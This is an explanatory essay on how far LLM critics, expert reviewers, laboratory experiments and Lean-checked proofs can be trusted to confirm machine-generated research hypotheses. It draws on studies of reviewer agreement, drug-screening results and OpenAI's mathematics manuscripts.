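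Many research hypotheses cannot be tested by rerunning a program. Software could check whether GPR153 and inflammatory genes are active in the same cells in existing data, and whether someone calculated that correlation correctly. But it could not show that the receptor causes the inflammation, because a third factor might drive both. A simulation would not settle the question either if its designers had to assume how the receptor works. Researchers have to change the receptor's activity in living cells or animals and measure the effect on inflammation.

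## What domain experts add, and where their judgment falls short

Researchers who run such experiments often know things that no LLM critic could have read. A vascular biologist might remember that the standard antibody for a receptor also binds to a related protein, or that a colleague tried the same idea years ago and dropped it without publishing. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that much of what scientists know about failure stays in abandoned notebooks, rejected grant applications and conversations within laboratories. Little of it reaches the text that models are trained on.

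Data from Bao and colleagues fit this explanation but don't prove it. They compared the hypotheses in scientists' papers with those that 26 models wrote for the same research questions. Scientists predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists predicted no effect, none of the models did.

An expert can also help by being wrong about different hypotheses than the models are. As the false-agreement formula showed, a second opinion is more useful when its errors overlap less with those of the first. Several recent studies compare experts with models closely enough to show where they differ, although most measure opinions and not whether those opinions are correct.

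### Ratings from 6,749 scientists

Bao and colleagues started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before a journal has accepted them) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's research question, background and hypotheses. The 26 models saw only the question and background, and proposed hypotheses. The researchers then sent each paper's authors five of the models' hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part, and after removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them. The average scientist spent about 15 minutes on the survey, so these were fairly quick judgments.

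The probability rating is the study's closest measure of accuracy. The scientists who gave it were unusually well qualified because they had already studied the question themselves. They gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own, which could be favouritism but could also reflect results they had seen. Nobody tested the machine-written hypotheses, so the study can't separate these explanations. The scientists also knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings.

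Three LLM judges rated the same hypotheses under the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges did best on probability of being true. Scientists gave weak ideas very low scores, while the judges placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely helped. The judges also favoured machine-written ideas. Gemini gave them an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own hypotheses.

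Bao and colleagues then used the scientists' ratings to train a reward model, which learns to score text the way people do. Given two hypotheses rated by the same biologist, it picked the one the biologist thought more likely to be true 67% of the time. It did about as well on novelty (69%) and slightly worse on feasibility (62%). Across the study, the new reward models beat the strongest existing evaluators by up to 27%, and by 14 percentage points on average.

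Bao and colleagues looked at 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. The reward model's 67% is higher, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging whole papers, while the model was predicting one person's ratings of short hypotheses. LLM judges that directly compared two hypotheses matched the scientists' novelty ratings 53% to 61% of the time, though their preferences changed when the researchers rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

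A laboratory could add such a reward model to its panel. Its errors might overlap less with those of ordinary critics, since it was trained on different data. But it learned what scientists consider probable, so it would also reproduce any mistake most of them share.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Ratings show how much experts and models disagree, but not why. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) instead compared individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human criticisms came from the official referee reports. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the authors' code and to web search, and raised up to five criticisms each. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from people and models on whether each one was correct, whether it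 mattered, and whether the reviewer had supported it.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human referee, but a smaller share of their reviews went to trivial points. In the last column, GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee is statistically significant, and the other two models are level with that referee.

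The models were especially good at laborious checks. They found statistical errors, and they examined the papers' code, which few referees have time to do. For one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions of the method the paper used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not checking code regularly.

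The most common weakness in the models' reviews was a failure to account for what is normal in a field, which made up 54 of the scientists' 260 comments on weaknesses. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but research teams at CERN usually keep that material internal. Another 37 comments were about reviews that described information as missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had failed to correct for a known bias, but the paper contained an equation for that correction.

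The most relevant result for panels is that AI reviewers repeated each other more often than people did. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, each from a different reviewer. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, about 3% from two people, and about 5% from a person and an AI. Part of the difference arises because the AI reviewers averaged four criticisms and the people nearly nine, and any given pair is more likely to match when both lists are short. Allowing for that, the AI reviewers repeated each other roughly three times as often as people did, rather than seven.

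People and models noticed different things. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. The three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that people raised, although they commented on the same part of the paper 83% of the time. Adding a person to a panel of models should therefore bring in more new objections than adding another model.

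A human reviewer can object to different details than the models do and still accept the same false hypotheses. All 82 papers in the study were eventually published, so it contains few obvious failures to test this on. The three models are about a year old, but newer ones did not clearly do better on a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the same data. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39% of the good criticisms that people had made, compared with 38% for Opus 4.5.

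### Judging novelty

Experts and LLMs can make very different errors when judging whether an idea is new. Sternlicht and colleagues, mostly affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, tested six LLM judges on ICLR 2026 submissions. They kept only papers at the extremes, such as highly rated ones whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. In one test, each judge had to choose between the idea from one of these papers and an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written after seeing only the name of the research area.

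The verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. One version told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. A second version left that sentence out and only asked which idea was novel. Without it, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower, which is below chance, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. The model must have been wrong about each of those pairs under one of the two prompts, whichever idea was novel.

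Access to earlier papers helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web search scored 11 points lower than the older Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Sometimes the papers misled the judge. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then reversed its verdict after reading two papers that each described one of the concepts.

Sternlicht and colleagues then asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing which idea came from a person. They chose 25 of the pairs because Claude Opus 4.6, their strongest judge on this task, had got them wrong. The professor chose the human idea in all 30. That is good evidence that an expert can catch errors a strong model makes, but it comes from one person, who needed about five hours. It also depends on whether a top-rated human idea really is more novel than one from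 a simple prompt. Ai2 has released the software that builds these tests (Wiggers, 2026, *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*), so other groups can repeat the comparison on new conference papers.

*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found another difference when six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, rated 1,381 ideas that experts had scored for novelty from 1 to 5. The models gave mostly 3s and 4s and rarely identified the ideas that experts had placed at either end of the scale. A panel of such models that treated a 3 as approval would therefore pass most of the ideas that the experts considered not novel at all.

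Experts and models may also disagree about feasibility. In *HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025), medical experts and an LLM judge rated 15 machine-written hypotheses. Their ratings correlated moderately for clarity (0.53) and impact (0.57), but less for feasibility (0.38) and originality (0.27). The correlation between their rankings of the hypotheses by feasibility was −0.08, or essentially none. A plausible reason is that experts have practical knowledge, such as how hard it is to recruit patients for a trial.

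Vasu and colleagues suggest that the judge may have given fluent writing more weight than scientific substance. If it did, its average scores were still lower than the experts' on all four qualities. The sample of 15 hypotheses is also too small to be sure that the judge's agreement with the experts differs between qualities. The true rank correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5 for feasibility and from about 0 to 0.8 for clarity.

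Novelty can be tested without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 400 machine-written ideas that didn't appear in earlier papers but partly matched later ones. A good novelty check should accept these ideas, but the existing checks that caught the most copied ideas also tended to reject the most of these. Comparing each claim in a proposal with earlier work cut one LLM judge's false rejections from 11.8% to 1.5%. A later paper on the same idea shows that other researchers thought it worth pursuing, but not that it was true, and there is no equivalent shortcut for checking whether an idea is true.

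### Experts disagree with each other

The studies so far mostly use expert judgment as the standard for testing models. Experts do less well when they are held to that standard themselves.

NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, twice sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021, according to Kim and colleagues. If each committee had accepted a quarter of submissions at random, the figure would have been about 75%. The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but an author could easily have got the opposite decision from equally qualified people.

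The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues also disagreed. For 27 of the papers, two scientists rated the same criticisms, and they agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. Because both considered most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. They agreed 60% of the time on whether a criticism mattered. The labels in SoundnessBench had a similar problem, since its expert researchers and the conference reviewers differed on about a fifth of the proposals.

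Disagreement among experts makes low agreement between models and experts harder to interpret. While building their system, Vasu and colleagues had three experts and Llama 3.1 70B label how closely one paper built on another. The experts agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.37, and the model agreed with them at 0.43. Claude Opus 4.7 matched scientists' verdicts on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists matched each other. We can hardly expect a model to agree with experts much more than they agree with each other, and on some tasks models already agree with experts that often.

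Disagreement is useful when experts differ because they know different things, but not when they differ because they are tired or guessing.

Experts also have preferences unrelated to truth. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, a hypothesis's rated probability influenced scientists' willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas less novel. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate them less likely to be true.

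Experts sensibly prefer probable ideas when a failed experiment wastes a year's work. That preference is another reason to audit a random sample of approved hypotheses, rather than only the ones experts want to pursue.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

An expert who calls an untested hypothesis probable is making a prediction that researchers can check. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models and human experts predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right about 20% of the time and the models 14% to 26%, so some of the leading models beat the experts. None was accurate enough to guide laboratory work.

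The experts' one large advantage over the models was knowing when they could predict a result. They also judged how predictable each outcome would be without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they considered least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of their confidence.

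A laboratory could ask experts how predictable each result is, rely on their verdict only where they say it is very predictable, and test the rest. But such cases are fairly rare. If the experts' accuracy was 20% overall and never fell below 5%, at most about one in five of their predictions can have been in the group that was right 80% of the time. A laboratory also probably has the least reason to test those hypotheses.

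Models seem to do better in some other fields. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and two co-authors published in *Nature* this year. Many such experiments measure how people respond to a message or a situation, and models' training data includes a great deal about that. In Yang and Shi's tests on neural networks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separated true hypotheses from false ones far better than smaller models did. *SciPredict* appeared in April 2026, before those models, and today's best would probably beat its 26%. An expert's advantage over a critic therefore depends on the field, and it may be shrinking.

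### What an expert's approval is worth

In the earlier example with correlated critics, one approval raised the chance that a hypothesis is true from 20% to 43%, and a second raised it to at most 58%. If an expert who makes just as many mistakes replaced the second critic, but the expert's errors correlated with the first critic's at 0.1 instead of 0.36, the two would both accept 11% of false hypotheses instead of 17%. The chance that a hypothesis is true after both approve it would then be at most 67%. It took three critics to reach that figure in the earlier table, so adding this expert to the first critic helps as much as adding two more critics.

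The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. The overlap in criticisms and the professor's 30 verdicts suggest that the correlation is lower between an expert and a model than between two models, but nobody seems to have measured it on research hypotheses with known answers. It would probably rise if the expert saw the critics' scores first, so a laboratory should record the expert's verdict before sharing the scores.

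An expert who can explain an objection may be more useful than this calculation implies. "That antibody binds to the wrong protein" is a claim that someone can check, and it can save months of work even if the expert's overall judgment of what is true is no better than a model's. Unexplained approval is much weaker evidence, because models are trained on many of the journals that experts read, and both can repeat the same mistakes.

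Expert approval, like approval by LLM critics, is not enough for certification, because only an audit can establish an upper limit on how often approved hypotheses are false. A laboratory needs this audit however eminent its experts are, and needs it most for hypotheses whose results the experts find hard to predict.

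## What experiments and computer-checked proofs add

An experiment provides a different kind of evidence from another opinion. Critics and experts can all repeat a mistake from the same papers, but whether a drug kills a tumour cell depends on the drug and the cell, so the cell can survive even when every critic and expert predicts it will die.

Suppose an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. A positive result multiplies the odds of truth by 16, and a negative result divides them by almost 5. In the earlier example with correlated critics, three approvals raised the chance of truth from 20% to at most 67%, and a fourth would raise it to at most 73%. A positive experimental result would instead raise it from 67% to 97%, and a negative one would lower it to 30%.

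### Co-Scientist and Robin in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist is one of the few hypothesis systems whose ideas have been tested in a laboratory. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it ranks hypotheses in a tournament. After a scientist enters a research goal, one agent produces ideas by searching the literature and simulating a debate between scientists, and another reviews them using web search. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses, partly through further simulated debates, and passes on the common reasons for winning and losing so that other agents can improve the ideas. The scientist receives an overview of the top-ranked proposals. All the agents run on Gemini 2.0, so the same model generates, reviews and ranks the hypotheses.

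For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, the system proposed existing drugs and other compounds, and scientists chose which ones to test. Some proposals, such as binimetinib and pacritinib, already had laboratory evidence behind them, while others, such as KIRA6, were new suggestions for this disease.

A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. According to Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, the researchers tested the selected candidates on four lines of leukaemia cells and one line of non-cancerous cells. The non-cancerous line is a control for whether a compound simply kills every kind of cell. KIRA6 was most active against the leukaemia line KG-1a and less active against MOLM-13 and HL-60. The example goal in the 2025 preprint was to find a drug that worked particularly well on MOLM-13. KIRA6 therefore looks like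 a success if the hypothesis was that it acts on some leukaemia cells, but a weaker one if the hypothesis was about MOLM-13.

A separate study used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows chronic liver injury. According to Thakur, the researchers tested 25 drugs on organoids, small three-dimensional cultures that reproduce some features of a human liver. Co-Scientist had suggested three of the drugs to change how cells regulate their genes, and two of those reduced scarring significantly. The preprint's outline of the experiment compares the suggested drugs with untreated organoids, a substance that causes fibrosis and a known inhibitor of fibrosis. The known inhibitor is useful because if the test can't detect its effect, a new drug's failure in the same test isn't evidence against that drug.

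In the third trial, researchers asked Co-Scientist to explain how certain pieces of DNA, called cf-PICIs, come to be in many species of bacteria. The researchers had spent about ten years working out the answer but had not yet published it. In two days, the system proposed that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of different viruses, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria. This matched the researchers' experiments. The system could not have drawn on the unpublished result, but it could have drawn on published work that pointed toward the same answer. One match is also not enough to estimate an error rate.

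These successes don't show whether the tournament's ranking predicted the laboratory results. Scientists chose which leukaemia drugs to test, so the hits may be due as much to their judgment as to the ranking. The fibrosis study had only three suggestions. Even if the drug that failed was ranked last, that would happen by chance one time in three. Two successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. To find out how well the ranking predicts results, a laboratory would have to test a random selection of proposals, including some low-ranked ones, without telling the people running the tests how each was ranked.

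Robin, a system described in *Nature* the same month, uses laboratory data to decide what to propose next. It searched for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. As Thakur describes, Robin proposed helping the retina's support cells clear away debris. After some initial experiments, it recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, a compound that blocks a group of enzymes called ROCK. The treated cells showed higher activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells move fats out. Robin then suggested two more drugs, ripasudil and KL001, and ripasudil also raised *ABCA1* activity.

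Ripasudil also blocks ROCK, so the second result makes it less likely that the first was a side effect specific to Y-27632. It still doesn't show that *ABCA1* is the reason the cells clear debris, or that clearing debris would preserve sight. Robin proposed the later candidates after seeing experimental results, so they don't show how well a model ranks ideas from text alone. Using those results helps a laboratory find good drugs, but it makes Robin a poor test of how reliable a critic's approval is.

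### Three hits from twelve drug pairs

A smaller study, *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues, 2025), measured a hit rate. The researchers asked GPT-4 for pairs of cheap, approved drugs that would harm a standard line of breast cancer cells without harming normal breast cells. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of non-cancer drugs, and the researchers found none of these pairs in the cancer literature. GPT-4 also chose two positive controls, pairs of established cancer drugs that ought to work, and two negative controls, pairs of drugs such as antihistamines that ought not to.

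The main measure was a synergy score, which measures how much a pair outperforms the better of its two drugs alone. Three of the 12 pairs scored higher than both positive controls. The table shows these three, the positive controls, and one weaker pair that the researchers retested. "Preference" is how much higher the score was in cancer cells than in normal ones.

| Pair | Synergy, first round | Synergy, retest | Preference, first round | Preference, retest |
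|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | 4.83 | – | 7.03 | – |
| Simvastatin + disulfiram | 3.29 | 4.75 | 1.85 | 2.41 |
| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | 2.49 | 1.10 | 3.69 | 3.60 |
| Doxorubicin + cyclophosphamide (positive control) | 1.02 | – | 3.27 | – |
| Disulfiram + hydroxychloroquine | 0.60 | 1.08 | 3.51 | −1.86 |
| Fulvestrant + palbociclib (positive control) | −2.59 | – | −0.49 | – |

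Three out of 12 is 25%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be from 5% to 57%. The measured hit rate also depends heavily on the choice of control. Nine of the 12 pairs beat the combination of fulvestrant and palbociclib, so the hit rate would have been 75% if that combination had been the only positive control.

The stronger control wasn't very demanding either. Cyclophosphamide had no significant effect on the cancer cells by itself, probably because the liver has to convert it into its active form, which doesn't happen in a dish of cancer cells. A pair that includes an inactive drug can hardly show much synergy. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues admit that it might have been wiser to pick the controls themselves. The synergy scores are also small. By the usual rule of thumb for the software they used, a score has to be above 10 to indicate clear synergy, and only one pair reached that,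 in its best range of doses.

The study most needs a third kind of control, a set of approved drugs paired at random. Twelve of the 18 drugs that GPT-4 chose were toxic to the cancer cells on their own, and several had already been tested on those cells. Random pairs of such drugs might have done nearly as well. Without this control, we can't tell from the 25% whether GPT-4's proposals were better than chance.

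After the first round, the researchers gave GPT-4 the results and asked for more ideas. Three of its four new pairs had positive synergy scores, compared with five of the first 12. The first round's reported figure of three out of 12 used a stricter standard than a score above zero. If GPT-4 had learned nothing from the results, at least three of the four new pairs would still have had positive scores more than a quarter of the time.

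No critics ranked these pairs, but the study shows how a critic could go wrong. The highest-scoring pair in the first round combined itraconazole, an antifungal, with atenolol, a blood pressure drug. GPT-4 had explained that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes. Itraconazole damages fungal membranes by blocking the production of ergosterol, which human cells don't make. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, it correctly answered no. A careful critic would have had good reason to reject the hypothesis, and so would have thrown out the round's highest-scoring pair.

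In a sense, the critic's verdict and the experimental result would both have been correct. The hypothesis contained a prediction that the two drugs together would harm the cells and an explanation of why. The synergy score supports the prediction but provides almost no evidence for the explanation.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The best evidence on how ratings of ideas compare with results comes from AI research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) follows up the same researchers' 2024 study, in which experts rated research ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human experts. All the ideas were about language models and covered topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy. The experts judged written proposals, much as an LLM critic does.

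For the follow-up, Si's group recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea at random from a topic they had chosen, without saying where it came from. Nineteen ideas were human and 24 were the AI's. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the method itself. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and the code, again without knowing the source of the idea. These are the average scores out of 10 before and after:

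| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher on every measure before the work and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell further than the other group's, and the difference is statistically significant on every measure. Their final deficit is less certain, because it is not significant on any measure when each idea is given one average score. It is therefore safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that they ended up worse.

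For a laboratory that screens ideas, the drop in effectiveness scores is the most worrying. Experts expected the AI's methods to work better than the human ones, but that advantage was gone after the experiments. Si and colleagues also checked whether ideas rated higher beforehand scored higher afterwards. The correlation was weak in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas it was moderately negative. If experts' ratings of a proposal predict results this poorly, training critics to match those ratings won't make the critics reliable predictors.

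The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change whether anyone has had the idea before. Perhaps the later reviewers looked more carefully, since they had a full paper and spent nearly an hour on each, or perhaps a disappointing result made the whole project look less original. The second explanation is possible because the final scores are still opinions. They are much better evidence than opinions about a plan, because the experiments had been run, but they don't directly measure whether each hypothesis was true.

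Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the gap. The people who worked on AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 on average, against 113), but they knew their topics slightly better, and reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Dropouts may have biased the result, since only 43 of 66 recruits finished, though all but one of the others left for personal reasons. The bigger limitation is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and a current model's ideas might lose less when someone tries them out.

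The study also gives a rough idea of what it costs to establish ground truth. Its researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per idea before computing costs. At that price, auditing 59 approved ideas, the minimum for a 5% error limit, would cost about $157,000. Laboratory biology is usually slower and more expensive.

### What a single experiment leaves open

A positive result can be luck. If a laboratory tests 12 useless drug pairs, and each has a 5% chance of passing by accident, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes. Three or more would pass only 2% of the time, so several positive results are harder to dismiss as luck than one. But these figures depend on the 5% being right, and a useless pair may beat a weak or noisy control much more often than that.

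A real result may also fail to carry over to patients. Tests on cells in a dish don't show whether a drug reaches the tumour, how fast the liver breaks it down, or what it does to the heart. Thakur notes that cell-line results can't replace the later tests needed to show that a treatment is safe and effective, and that organoids reproduce only some features of an organ. Most compounds that kill tumour cells in a dish never become treatments. The experiments so far support the hypothesis that KIRA6 slows the growth of some leukaemia cells, but not the hypothesis that it treats leukaemia.

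Many hypotheses make several claims, and one experiment rarely tests them all. BioDisco's final hypothesis about the receptor GPR153 involved a long chain of named proteins. Mice without the receptor developed less thickening of the artery wall, which supports a link between the two ends of the chain but leaves open whether the signal passes through each protein in between. If a chain has five links and each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole chain has only a 59% chance. A laboratory that records "confirmed" after testing only the two ends will therefore underestimate its panel's error rate. Before the experiment, it should write down which claim the result will count for or against.

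A negative result is ambiguous too, since a true hypothesis can fail a test if, for example, the dose was too low or the cells were unhealthy. One reason to include a positive control is that if it also fails, the problem is probably in the experiment.

Replication deals with some of these problems. In the breast cancer study, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues retested three of the drug pairs that had scored above zero. All three did so again, so their positive scores were probably not luck. But the score for dipyridamole and mebendazole fell by more than half. Disulfiram and hydroxychloroquine had seemed to work better on cancer cells than on normal ones, but in the second test they worked better on normal cells. The researchers did not retest itraconazole and atenolol, the pair with the highest score in the first round.

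How much a repeat experiment adds depends on what changes from the first one. Suppose again that 20% of hypotheses are true, that a true one passes each test 80% of the time, and that a false one passes 5% of the time by luck. Suppose also that 10% of false hypotheses always pass because of a flaw in the method, such as an antibody that binds to the wrong protein.

| Evidence | False hypotheses that pass | Chance that a hypothesis that passes is true |
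|---|---|---|
| One experiment | 14.5% | 58% |
| The same experiment twice | 10.2% | 61% |
| Two experiments with unrelated methods | 2.1% | 88% |

Repeating the same experiment rules out most false hypotheses that passed by chance, but none that passed because of a flaw in the experiment. Errors can be correlated across experiments, just as they can across critics. Researchers can often reduce this correlation by using a different antibody, cell type or laboratory, whereas it is much harder to find a language model trained on different text.

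### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the main exception to this uncertainty, because a computer can check a proof completely. The most widely used program for this is Lean, which first appeared in 2013. It addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally check every result. A user writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

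A proof checked in Lean is certification in the full sense, and it needs neither a panel nor a calibration sample. The remaining technical risk is a bug in Lean's kernel, which has had one that could have let false proofs through. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, points out in the talk *Lean* (2026) that users can export a proof and check it independently, which makes one bug unlikely to go unnoticed.

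Proofs in ordinary language, by contrast, are hard to confirm without expert review, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged when the company posted its attempts at ten research-level problems that February. In October the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, far more than experts could quickly read. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

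OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, quotes OpenAI's notes on the release, which had warned that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". None of the three had Lean code, and any other checks they had been through missed the error. Lean very probably would have caught it, since a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the step before.

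Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code were withdrawn. That is under 1%, but it isn't an error rate, because it reflects only what came to light within a day, and nobody had checked a random sample. The withdrawals also show how errors can spread in a batch of machine-written research. One mistake led to all three, because two of the papers had built on the first.

A proof checked in Lean can also mislead, because the theorem in the code may not be the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post about how to interpret such claims, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. The code looks right, but it allows any natural number, and Lean counts 0 as one. Since 0³ + 0³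 = 0³, the statement in the code is false, and Lean would never accept a proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because Lean can accept its proof. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof that establishes nothing of interest.

OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but by Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Its code covers only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that the computer had verified the whole paper.

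Checking the statement can be a large job in itself. The company Axiom recently used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the Xena blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. Sometimes even running the check is hard. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the blogger's computer ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, on which the code compiled.

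A laboratory could ask a panel of LLM critics whether a Lean statement matches the theorem in a paper. This question is much narrower than whether the theorem is true, and critics might answer it well. But their answer would still be an opinion, and they could all miss the same mismatch, such as a mishandled zero.
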